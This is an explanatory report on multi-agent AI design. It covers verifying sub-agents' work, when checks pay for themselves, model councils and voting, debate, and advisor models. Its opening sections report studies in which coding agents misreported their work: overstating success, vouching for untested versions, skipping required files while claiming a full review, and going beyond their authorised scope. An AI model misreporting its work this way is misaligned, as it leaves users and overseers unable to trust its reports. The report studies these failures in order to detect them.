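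### Claims of completion and evidence the agent can rerun

A sub-agent's reply that "the refund code is done and all the tests pass" is an unverified claim. If the sub-agent also returns the identifier of a saved version and a test command, the coordinating agent can put that version in a clean copy of the project and run the command itself. This adds few tokens, because the harness can run the tests and return only the failures.

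Agents' claims of completion are unreliable enough to justify agreeing on checks in advance. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers. They found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support. The work itself wasn't necessarily wrong in those cases, since an agent can do good work and describe it inaccurately.

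They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because every instruction began with a comment and the new routine discarded instructions that did. Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time.

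Asking an agent whether it is finished may only produce another claim that it is. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to recheck a feature item by item. The agent reported that all ten tasks were in place and the feature worked end to end. In the next message, the developer reported a database error caused by a missing column.

Reports of failure seem more trustworthy than reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, found that records contradicted nine final reports, all of which had claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With so few of these reports, their true error rate could still be as high as about 13%, but a coordinating agent that can't check everything should focus on the sub-agents that report success. In one of the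 nine cases, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run. The brief therefore asks for a saved version, and the coordinating agent should test that version rather than the sub-agent's working copy.

For work that doesn't produce code, the harness's log can serve as evidence of what the agent did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents sets of files to review, and in 67.9% of runs they left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. A coordinating agent can find the skipped files without reading the review, by comparing the list of required files with the log of files opened. The log can't show whether the agent understood the files it opened.

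### When a check pays for itself

Here *p* is the chance that the work is correct before any check, and *L* is still the loss from an unnoticed error. Let *d* be the share of errors that the check catches, and *R* the cost of redoing the work. Without a check, an error costs *L*. With one, an error that the check catches costs *R* instead. Before subtracting its own cost, the check is therefore worth at least

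(1 − *p*) × *d* × (*L* − *R*)

It is usually worth more, because redoing the work may also produce a good result, worth *V*. But the second attempt could be wrong too, so the formula gives a true minimum only if that attempt succeeds with a probability of at least *L*/(*V* + *L*). For Ruth's booking, with *V* at 100 and *L* at 200, that probability is two thirds. If her guests are flying in and *L* is 1,000, it is 91%, so the agent should check the second attempt as well.

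The single agent books Ruth's restaurant correctly 80% of the time, for a value of 35. Suppose a fresh agent checks the booking against her list of requirements, catches 60% of errors and costs 4. If searching again costs 5, each caught error saves at least 195 after that cost. The check is then worth at least 0.2 × 0.6 × 195 = 23.4, or 19.4 after its own cost, which raises the single agent's value to at least 54.4.

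The same check adds less value when sub-agents make the booking. They are right 86% of the time and cost 19 to run again, so the check is worth 0.14 × 0.6 × 181 = 15.2, or 11.2 after its cost. This raises their value from 39 to about 50. The single agent, which was slightly behind without a check, is now ahead. It is therefore worth working out what a check on one agent would achieve before adding more agents to improve reliability.

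When little is at stake, the check isn't worth making. If Ruth were booking a table for two that she could cancel without charge, *L* might be 20, and the check would be worth 1.8, less than the 4 it costs.

A check can also reject good work. If it rejects a share *f* of correct results, the agent redoes correct work with probability *p* × *f*. Rejecting 10% of good bookings would waste only 0.8 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on repeated searches. The greater danger is that the agent replaces a correct booking with a wrong one. If the second search is right 80% of the time, that adds an expected loss of 0.2 × 300 = 60 to each false alarm, and the total expected loss becomes 0.8 × 0.1 × 65 = 5.2. With a loss of 65 per false alarm, the check is no longer worthwhile when it rejects about 37% of good bookings. The agent can avoid most of this loss by keeping the rejected version until it has looked at the reason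 for the rejection, so the checker should have to name the criterion that failed and show the evidence.

False alarms also become a larger share of all alarms as the work improves. With *d* at 60% and *f* at 10%, 60% of alarms are real when the work is right 80% of the time, but only 24% are real when it is right 95% of the time.

Developers can estimate both rates before relying on a checker. They can plant errors in finished work and count how many the checker finds, then give it work they know is good and count how often it flags a problem.

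### How checks fail

A check that catches nothing is worse than no check, because it uses tokens and makes bad work look safe. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with the help of six expert annotators. Their taxonomy, MAST, sorts failures into 14 types in three groups, covering poor specifications, agents working at cross purposes, and verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts 23.5% of failures in the verification group, apparently based on MAST's own counts. Agents stopped too early in 6.2% of all failures, skipped or only partly carried out verification in 8.2%, and verified wrongly in 9.1%. So adding a verification step to a system that lacks one would address only part of the problem.

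*Think Locally, Explain Globally* also applied the taxonomy to its own agents' investigations. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones, and the gap was similarly wide for two other models. Part of that gap follows from the definition, because an agent that checks its answer and still submits a wrong one must have checked badly. But incorrect verification also appeared in up to half of successful runs, so a good outcome doesn't show that the check worked.

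The absence of an error message doesn't show that the work is correct. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, about 75% of failures were silent, meaning the system ran to the end and returned a wrong answer without any sign of trouble.

According to Anthropic's January 2026 guide, the most significant failure of sub-agents that verify work is the "early victory problem", in which the verifier runs one or two tests, sees them pass and declares success. Anthropic recommends giving the verifier concrete criteria, having it test several scenarios, including edge cases, and inputs that should fail, and explicitly telling it to run the whole test suite before passing anything. The guide doesn't report how often the problem occurs or how much these measures help.

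In the guide's sample program, one agent writes code and a second agent, the verifier, receives the requirements, the list of changed files and instructions to run every test. If the verifier objects, the program adds its objections to the requirements and tries again, up to three times. But the program takes the verdict from the verifier's written reply, so a pass is only a model's claim. It would be safer for the program to run the tests itself and read the results directly, leaving the verifier to look for problems that the tests can't reveal.

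Checking each part separately can also miss errors that exist only between the parts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (*Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, 2026) planted 73 contradictions in sets of legal documents by changing a figure in some documents but not others. Agents had to review the documents and report anything suspicious. Sometimes one agent worked alone, sometimes it could choose to delegate, and sometimes it had to divide the documents among sub-agents and couldn't read them itself. All three arrangements had roughly the same budget. The table shows the share of planted contradictions that survived each stage, averaged over three models.

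| Stage | One agent | Delegation optional | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some agent or agents read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both figures reached the coordinating agent | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The final report flagged the contradiction | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Sub-agents that had to divide the documents found more of the evidence, but they passed on both figures in only 35% of the cases where they had read both. The share of final reports that flagged the contradiction fell from 16.2% to 13.2%, which could be chance, but the loss between reading and reporting is too large to be chance. When one sub-agent had read both figures, the final report flagged the contradiction in 34.2% of cases, compared with 22.5% when a single agent handled the same cases. When different sub-agents had read them, the final report flagged it in 10.0% of cases, compared with 18.9%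 for a single agent.

Each sub-agent's report could be accurate about its own documents, so a checker that compared every report with its sources would pass them all, even if the reports contradicted each other. This is a difficulty for contract-first decomposition, because splitting a task makes the parts easier to check but also creates new ways for them to disagree. The agent that splits the task therefore has to plan a check on the combined result too. In the document review, it could ask every sub-agent for a table of key figures with their sources, and then compare the tables. Zhang and colleagues suggest structured reports of this kind but haven't tested them.

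All three models found the most contradictions when delegation was optional, though more than half of the average gain came from Claude Haiku 5.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a coordinating agent should be able to read the sources itself and that sub-agents' assignments should sometimes overlap. This duplicates some reading, which was treated purely as waste in earlier cases.

### Choosing a checker

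| Checker | Good at finding | Likely to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Errors in anything with an exact right answer | Whatever nobody thought to test | Writing them |
| Fresh agent, same model | Broken criteria and gaps that the author overlooked | Mistakes that both copies tend to make | A brief and a reading of the result |
| Different model | Some mistakes peculiar to the first model | Mistakes that both models make | The same, at that model's price |
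| Person | Misread intentions, bad taste, facts that no file contains | Details buried in long logs | Attention and waiting |

Tests should come first where possible, because the coordinating agent can rerun them with almost no effort and the results aren't open to argument. But passing them shows only that the work meets the conditions they cover. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an experiment in which all 122 verdicts that agents delivered were correct, though 16 responses misreported the facts and 11 others went beyond their authorised scope.

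A fresh agent running the same model brings a new context but no new knowledge. The new context is why Cognition's reviewer found bugs that the coding agent had missed. Abrams's agents verified every fact about ten national parks but accepted a wrong list of parks, and a second copy of the model could easily have accepted the same list.

A different model might not miss the same errors. Two checkers that each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses are unrelated, but still only 60% if they miss exactly the same errors. None of the studies here compares a same-model checker with a different-model one on the same work, so the real figure could be anywhere between the two.

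Better criteria can improve a checker without changing the model. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 419 agents' reports with the records of the work and asked it to find unfaithful claims. In a second setup, called FaithDetector, they also told it to look for specific kinds of discrepancy, such as a test result that the agent attributed to the wrong version. FaithDetector's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that counts both missed errors and false alarms, was 93.1, about 13 points higher than with the request alone. The list of discrepancies came from the same collection of conversations as the reports, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

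A separate checker isn't always necessary. According to Anthropic's January guide, stronger coordinating models can increasingly judge their sub-agents' work themselves. A separate checker is still useful when the coordinating model is weaker, when checking needs special tools, or when a company wants a fixed checkpoint.

Only a person can say what Ruth wants, but Tomašev and colleagues note that people are poor at finding errors in long records of an agent's reasoning. An agent that asks a person to check its work should therefore show them something short, such as the restaurant's name, price and photographs of the entrance, and ask a specific question.

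### Work without a cheap check

Some work has no test, and a second agent may be no better at judging it than the first was at doing it. Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns warns that a verifier may not catch problems when evaluating a creative approach is as hard as producing one. Even with a detailed scoring guide, people can disagree about the same piece of work. The DeepMind rule would have the agent keep splitting such work, but a speech meant to make Ruth's mother laugh is no easier to check when four sub-agents write a paragraph each.

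The coordinating agent can do this work itself, because it has read everything Ruth has said about her mother and a sub-agent would need most of that in its brief. This avoids a handoff that could make the result worse, though the result may still be poor.

The coordinating agent can also divide the task between facts and judgement. A sub-agent can list restaurants that have step-free access, can seat thirty, handle nut allergies and cost less than the limit, and the coordinating agent can verify each of those facts. Neither can test whether Ruth's mother would enjoy a restaurant, so the choice among them stays with the agent that knows Ruth's preferences, or with Ruth. Code reviews and research reports can be divided in a similar way, because another agent can check that a citation supports a claim even if nobody can test whether the argument is interesting.

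Judging work is sometimes much easier than producing it, if the right person is judging. Ruth can see in ten seconds that an invitation sounds too formal. The agent should show her a short sample early, so that it doesn't write thirty personal versions in the wrong tone, and use her answer as a criterion for the rest. It should also limit the number of revisions. Anthropic warns that a generator and a verifier can go back and forth without reaching an acceptable result, and recommends a maximum number of rounds, after which the system either asks a person or returns its best attempt with the remaining problems listed.

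## Councils of models that answer the same question

An agent that can't test a result can consult a council instead. Every member answers the whole question, so a council is worth the extra compute only if its members make different mistakes and the agent has some way to tell whose answer is right.

### Three councils in use

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a small program called LLM Council in November 2025. According to his description, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025), several models answer the user's question, then review and rank each other's work, and a "Chairman LLM" writes the final response. VentureBeat reports that the default members were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, with Gemini 3 as chairman, and that the program removes the models' names before they rank the answers. The chairman's response is a single text that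 may leave out disagreements among the models.

Karpathy noticed that models quite often ranked another model's answer above their own, so they weren't simply favouring themselves. But when he used the council to read book chapters, the members consistently ranked GPT-5.1 first and Claude last, while he found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini. Although this is one reader's impression, it suggests that models can agree on a taste the user doesn't share, and their agreement will then make the wrong answer look like a clear winner.

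Perplexity, an AI search company, launched its Model Council in February 2026. According to CIOL, it sends the question to three models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, and a separate model resolves conflicts where it can and writes one answer. That answer marks where the three agreed and where they disagreed. AiNews reports that only subscribers to Perplexity's Max plan could use it at launch.

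Microsoft built a council into Researcher, the Copilot agent that writes long reports. Microsoft's announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), explains that a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI each write a complete report. A judge model then adds a cover letter on where the reports agree, where they differ in magnitude, framing or interpretation, and what only one of them found. Microsoft keeps both reports in full, so a user can trace a disagreement back to the original text. The drawback is that somebody has to read two long reports.

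The announcement gives no test results for Council. Its advertised gain of 7 points on a benchmark of research tasks came from a different option, Critique, in which a second model reviews and improves the first model's draft.

### What a vote can add

Suppose three models answer a question with two possible answers, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

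0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

Suppose that half the time all three models give one shared answer, which is right 70% of the time, and otherwise they vote independently. The majority is then right 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 78.4% = 74.2% of the time, which is half the gain over a single model that fully independent voting would give. Adding members raises accuracy, but the gain is still half of what independent voting would give. Nine independent voters would be right 90.1% of the time, but nine that share an answer half the time would be right only about 80% of the time, and no number of them could exceed 85%.

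Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, use a standard formula for this effect. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two members' errors, then *n* members are worth

*n* / (1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1))

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/*ρ*. In the example *ρ* is 0.5, so three members count as 1.5 independent voters, nine count as 1.8, and a thousand count as just under 2.

Voting also amplifies whatever tendency the members have. If each is right only 40% of the time on a two-option question, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time. With more options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more than any wrong answer.

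The members' relative strength also matters. If one member is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the best member alone. The vote changes the best member's answer only when the other two agree against it, and that helps on balance only if each of them is right more than 75% of the time. A council therefore needs members that are similar in ability and make different mistakes.

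### Why the members share mistakes

Repeated answers from one model come from the same learned probabilities. If a model has learned something false about how restaurants handle deposits, asking it nine times will produce a large majority of answers that repeat the error. Repeated sampling removes slips, such as an arithmetic mistake in one run, but not consistent errors.

Related models also share much of what they learned. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and found more agreement between models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size. When two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, probably because Meta had built one on the other. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, so the strongest candidates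 for a council tend to be the ones whose mistakes overlap most.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. By the formula above, any number of models with errors this correlated would be worth less than 1.4 independent voters. The suggested causes are overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback, and similar architecture. But forecasting exaggerates the problem, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, whatever its training data.

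*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) avoids that difficulty by using questions with fixed answers. It compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions, and all the models got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to repeat it each time they were asked, so neither repeated sampling nor a model from a second vendor would have exposed the error. The sample is too small to rule out chance.

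### Current frontier councils against their best member

Several experiments compare a mixed council with its strongest member. *From Small to Large* (2026) had twelve models answer medical questions. *BioEVAL* (2026) used 359 multiple-choice questions in bioengineering, and *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) had models predict how well new ventures would do. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, built a council that writes long research answers. The last column of the table shows the best combination the researchers found after seeing the results.

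| Task | Best member | Council | Best council in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 88.3% | 88.0% (all twelve) | 89.4% (four models) |
| Bioengineering questions | 90.0% | Not given | 92.5% (five models) |
| Predicting ventures (correlation with outcomes) | 0.74 | 0.69 (top three) | 0.77 (two models) |
| Long research answers (score out of 100) | 70.5 | 71.0 (three models) | Not tested |

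The last column is an upper limit on what simple voting or averaging could deliver, because a developer can't choose in hindsight. Even then, the gains are small and the prices are high. The twelve-model vote cost 10.2 times as much as the best medical model, and the best four-model council cost 3.1 times as much for a gain of 1.1 points.

The experiment by Wu and colleagues most closely resembles the deployed products. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answered 100 research tasks without web access. Grok 4.6 organised the three answers into notes on claims, conflicts and calculations, then wrote the final answer from those notes in a second call. The council used five model calls per task. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 6.2 points and Gemini by 8.3, but its lead over a single call to Opus 5 was only 0.5, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.6.

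That result is more favourable to councils than it looks if the user doesn't know which model is best, because a council protects them from relying on a weaker one. But a trial on a few dozen of their own tasks would probably reveal a gap of six points or more, and they could then use the best model alone.

The notes also lost much of what made the members different. The council's final answer met only 51% of the requirements that exactly one member had met. One AI judge did the scoring, and Grok may have added its own knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show how much combining the answers contributed.

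Averaging numerical answers has worked more clearly. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), models predicted how much attention a crowd of readers would pay to a text. The average of five models' predictions beat the best single model, even when that model was left out of the average. When one model's estimate is too high and another's is too low, averaging cancels part of both errors, whereas a vote can only choose one of the fixed options. The advantage became doubtful when the researchers removed every model from the strongest family.

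Evidence that a mix of vendors makes a better panel is weak too. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tried different panels of three AI judges and concluded that vendor diversity improves them. But the panel it selected, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, was right in 74.7% of cases, and replacing the Google model with a second OpenAI model only lowered that to 74.4%. With a little over 220 cases per panel, the gap is less than one case.

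### Debate at an equal budget

Some councils let members read each other's answers and revise their own. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested whether this discussion helps, using 23 small open models. In each debate, three copies of a model answered, revised their answers twice after reading each other's responses, and then voted. Because a debate produced nine answers, they compared it with a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The table gives average accuracy, which for biographies is the share of checkable claims that were correct.

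| Task | One answer | Debate | Debate with assigned personalities | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| School word problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 88.5% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 75.2% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% | 80.6% |
| Biographies | 54.6% | 55.6% | 51.8% | 64.6% |

Debate beat a single answer on three of the four tasks with definite answers. Compared with nine independent answers, it tied on three of those tasks and did worse on the fourth, common-sense questions, while taking 1.6 times as long and using 3.4 times as many tokens. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, and the extra tokens came from debaters rereading each other's output.

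Repeated answers to the academic questions were also far from independent. A vote among nine independent voters, each right 70% of the time, would be right at least 90% of the time, but the actual vote was right 76.8% of the time. By a rough calculation, the two-option example would give the same result if the nine voters shared one answer about two thirds of the time.

Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. Across ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% before members saw each other's answers to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed flat. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities they started with, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But debate can also lead a team to abandon a right majority, and mixed teams that debated still scored 1 point lower than a simple vote over nine answers from the models in those teams. Ferreira and colleagues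 therefore credit the gain to the mix of models and the voting. On knowledge questions, some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by 10 points or more, and this happened more often with voting alone than with debate.

Giving copies of one model three near-identical personalities lowered scores by 4 to 7 points on the harder tasks. Three very different personalities lowered them less but still didn't beat plain debate on average. Varying the randomness of the answers made no difference. So a developer who has only one model can't turn it into a diverse council by giving the copies different personalities.

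Debate transcripts also grow with every round, and some models ran out of context and returned blank answers, which counted as wrong. When Ferreira and colleagues reran those cases with larger context windows, debate's 1.8-point deficit against voting almost disappeared.

Nguyen and colleagues build this competition for space into a theory. With a window of *W* tokens, a question of *q*, messages of *m* tokens from each of the other members and a small overhead *c*, the room left for thinking is

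*g* = *W* − *q* − (*n* − 1)*m* − *c*

If the window holds 4,000 tokens, the question takes 300, each message 600 and the overhead 100, an agent working alone has 3,600 tokens left for thinking. In a group of five, where it reads four messages, it has 1,200, and in a group of seven it has none. Reading the other agents' messages helps only if they improve an agent's best possible answer by more than the lost thinking worsens it, and Nguyen and colleagues found no reliable improvement of that kind.

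One study compared debate with voting in 980 combinations of model, task, group size and context window, using five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Voting without discussion did at least as well as debate in 93% of the combinations, and a single agent did at least as well as the debating group in 47%. Debate's disadvantage was very large in the smallest windows and vanished in windows of several thousand tokens or more. Context space is therefore no reason to avoid debate when a frontier model is given a short question, though the cost of the extra tokens still is. Space matters again when members exchange reports of tens of thousands of tokens.

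Both studies used small models on questions with short answers, and larger models may make better use of each other's arguments. But the pattern matches Tran and Kiela's result, where one agent with the whole thinking budget mostly beat a group that shared it.

### Counting the votes more carefully

A plain majority vote counts a confident answer and a guess equally. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) gave less weight to uncertain answers. They drew 128 answers to each question from one small model and sorted them into 16 groups of eight. A group whose answers mostly agreed kept most of its vote. A group whose answers were scattered passed most of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. On one philosophy question, ten groups backed a wrong answer and six backed the right one. The ten reasoned inconsistently, and enough of their votes moved to the six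 to change the result.

Over 12,032 questions, this raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%, a small gain for 128 answers per question. Even a perfect way of choosing among the 16 groups would have reached only 44.7%, because on the other questions no group had picked the right answer. Better counting can't supply knowledge the model lacks, so for that an agent needs a stronger model, a source or a person.

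Sakai and colleagues also asked the model how likely each of its answers was to be true. The ratings were slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among repeated answers was a better guide to confidence, at least in that small model.

### Members who hold different facts

All these experiments gave every member the same question and the same information. Discussion should help more when each member knows something the others don't. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. According to *Consilience* (2026), Stasser and Titus introduced the idea in 1985, and a later meta-analysis found that human groups discuss facts everyone knows much more than facts only one person knows, and so often choose wrongly.

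Suppose Ruth's agent asks four models to choose between two restaurants. All four know that the Mill is closer, cheaper and better reviewed. Each also knows a different advantage of the Garden: a step-free entrance, a separate kitchen for allergies, a private room, or a refundable deposit. Together they know four points for the Garden and three for the Mill, and the Garden's points matter more. But each model knows three points for the Mill and only one for the Garden, so all four start out preferring the Mill.

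The groups of four in the Anthropic experiment described earlier were in this position. Each decision had two options, so a coin toss would have been right half the time. Every model's groups except those running Claude Mythos 5 did much worse than that, over 400 decisions each. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the models could weigh the evidence but failed to exchange it. Anthropic relates the result to human groups, in which people never mention the facts only they know, or don't press them once a consensus has formed.

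More members don't help here, because each has been given the same kind of misleading selection of facts. The agent that calls the council should therefore give every member all the evidence, preferably as original documents. If the members read only the agent's summary, any detail it left out will be missing from every answer, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The agent should also leave out its own preferred answer, so that the members don't start from a consensus.

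When the evidence is too long for every member to read, the agent can ask each one to list facts with their sources before anyone makes a recommendation. It can then combine the lists and either make the decision itself or give the full list to the council. Telling members to trust whoever disagrees would be a poor substitute. In another of Anthropic's experiments, one of four sources lied at a set rate, and Sonnet models' accuracy at choosing routes fell to 62% as that rate rose. An agent that deferred to every lone dissenter would be even easier to mislead. If each fact has a source, the agent can check the dissenter's claim.

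### When to convene a council

If a council matched the best medical council, it would cost Ruth's agent 3.1 times as much as working alone, adding 10.5 to a cost of 5, and would improve reliability by at most 1.1 percentage points. When an unnoticed error costs Ruth 200, each point is worth 3, so the council would gain at most 3.3, well below its added cost. When an error costs her 1,000, each point is worth 11 and the gain is at most 12.1, barely above the added cost. In that case, asking Ruth is far better than using the council or working alone.

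A council makes most sense when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, no test can settle the question, and the available person is unlikely to know the answer. Suppose an ambiguous clause in a venue's contract might let the venue cancel a month before the party. Ruth can't tell what the clause means, and once she signs she can't easily get out. Two or three models from different companies, each given the whole contract, may notice different problems in the wording. If one model is clearly better at reading contracts, it makes more sense to ask that one alone.

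If a question has a short, definite answer but a model's answers vary from run to run, taking several samples from that model is simpler than using a council. This method matched or beat debate in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, and it needs no second supplier or discussion. If a test exists, the agent should use it. Running a refund function on the dates of a clock change is better evidence of whether it handles the change than three opinions. Long reports can't be put to a vote, so a council needs a model to merge them, and that model drops some details.

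The agent can also save calls by asking two models first and a third only if they disagree. On a two-option question, this always gives the same result as polling all three, because the third vote can't change the outcome when the first two match. If the models' answers are independent and each is right 70% of the time, this takes an average of 2.4 answers instead of 3.

### Disagreement as a reason to escalate

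Disagreement within a council may be more useful as a warning than for choosing an answer. The table continues the example of three models that are each right 70% of the time on a two-option question.

| | Independent members | Members who share one answer half the time |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| All three agree | 37% of questions | 68.5% of questions |
| The answer is right when all three agree | 92.7% | 76.1% |
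| The majority's errors that come with a split vote | 87.5% | 36.6% |

When the vote is two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time in both columns, so an agent that accepts the result does no better than if it had asked a single model. If the agent instead escalates every split, it catches seven eighths of the majority's errors when the members are independent, but it has to escalate 63% of questions. Members that share answers split less often, and the agent then misses nearly two thirds of the errors.

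The agent's next step depends on what the members disagree about. If two models differ over whether a restaurant's deposit is refundable, the agent can read the restaurant's terms without asking anyone. If they agree on the terms but differ over whether a quiet room matters more than a short journey, only Ruth can answer that. A cover letter like Microsoft's identifies the point of disagreement, so the agent can ask her one question instead of showing her two reports. Differences in wording or emphasis don't need to be escalated.

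Agreement among models is a weaker signal than disagreement. *AcuityBench* (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro how urgently patients needed care and compared the spread of their answers with that of clinicians. The models' combined answers were closer to the clinicians' than a single model's were on average, but still far more certain. The models often agreed on cases where doctors disagreed, so an agent that escalated only when its council split would have missed some of the cases most in need of a doctor.

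## A cheaper model that consults a stronger one

Using a council means paying for several models to answer the whole question. On a long task, an agent may need a stronger model's judgement at only one or two points. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (April 2026) introduced a tool that lets a cheaper model do all the work and consult a more expensive one when it reaches a decision it can't reasonably make itself.

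### How the advisor tool works

The developer adds the advisor to the cheaper model's list of tools. The cheaper model searches, edits files and runs tests, and decides when to call the advisor. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Advisor tool*, the server then gives the advisor the whole transcript, including the instructions, every tool result and whatever the cheaper model has just written, so the cheaper model doesn't send a question. The advisor returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, typically in 400 to 700 tokens, and the cheaper model carries on. The advisor can't call tools, and the cheaper model receives its advice but not its reasoning.

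This reverses the design of Anthropic's research system, in which a strong model holds the whole task and cheaper sub-agents see only their briefs. With an advisor, there are no briefs to write or reports to merge, so no details are lost in those steps. But one agent still does everything in sequence, in a single context window. A strong coordinating agent therefore suits tasks with a lot of independent reading, while an advisor suits a long chain of linked steps, such as a change across many files.

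The documentation suggests an Opus or Fable model as the advisor for Sonnet or Haiku, and its examples use Claude Opus 5.5. It describes the tool as a poor fit for single questions, with nothing to plan, and for work where every step needs the stronger model. The benefit shrinks as the cheaper model's ability approaches the advisor's.

### What Anthropic measured

| Test | Cheaper model alone | With the advisor | Cost with the advisor |
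|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual: Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 74.8% | 11.9% less than Sonnet alone |
| BrowseComp: Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.6 | 19.7% | 41.2% | 85% less than Sonnet alone |
| SWE-bench Pro: Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 | 63.2% | About 74% | 37% less than Fable 5 alone |

Each cost has a different baseline. Only the first row shows that using the cheaper model with an advisor cost less than using it alone. BestHub's *How Anthropic's Advisor Strategy Boosts Sonnet Scores by 2.7%* reports that Sonnet cost $1.09 per task alone and $0.96 with the advisor.

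Anthropic changed more than the advisor in that comparison, though. Sonnet could think before acting when it worked alone, but the advised run had thinking turned off and a special system prompt added. Some of the saving may therefore come from the missing thinking tokens, and some of the 2.7 points from the prompt. Anthropic also reports that the advisor gave Sonnet higher scores at lower cost on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where thinking was off in both runs and neither used the special prompt. That comparison isolates the advisor's effect better, but the announcement's text gives no figures for it.

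With an advisor, Haiku's score more than doubled, but it still got most questions wrong and scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone. The pair also costs more than Haiku alone. It is good value only if a wrong answer does little harm.

The third row combines several sources. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* says the pair came within 10% of Fable 5's score at 63% of the price, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* puts it at about 92% of the score with roughly one consultation per task. The advisor adds less than these figures suggest, because Sonnet 5 alone reaches 79% of Fable 5's score. Sonnet 5 scored 63.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap* (2026), and Fable 5 scored 80.0%, according to R&D World (2026). If the runs are comparable, the advisor closed about 60% of the gap. Anthropic doesn't state what Sonnet 5 alone cost.

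Anthropic also leaves out the stronger model at lower effort, which may be the main alternative to using an advisor. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, recommends testing this because a stronger model at low effort can cost less than a weaker one at high effort. His main example compares two versions of Fable, so it doesn't show whether a stronger model at low effort does better than a weaker one with an advisor.

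### How an expensive model can lower the bill

The advisor writes little, and good advice can shorten the work. Suppose Sonnet 5 would need 50 steps for a task, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to its history, 500 of them written by Sonnet. After ten steps it consults Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Reading the 20,000-token transcript costs 16 cents and writing 1,600 tokens of reasoning and advice costs 6.4 cents, for a total of 22.4 cents.

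If the advice cuts the run from 50 steps to 40, Sonnet avoids writing the last ten steps and rereading its history when it is longest. This saves about 28 cents at the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* ($2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens), with the usual discount for cached text. The consultation pays for itself if it removes about eight steps.

A consultation after step 40 would cost about 70 cents, since the transcript is then 80,000 tokens long. Only ten steps would be left to shorten, so the consultation would have to catch a mistake to be worth the price. For difficult coding tasks, the documentation recommends consulting once after some initial reading and again after the files and test results are in the transcript.

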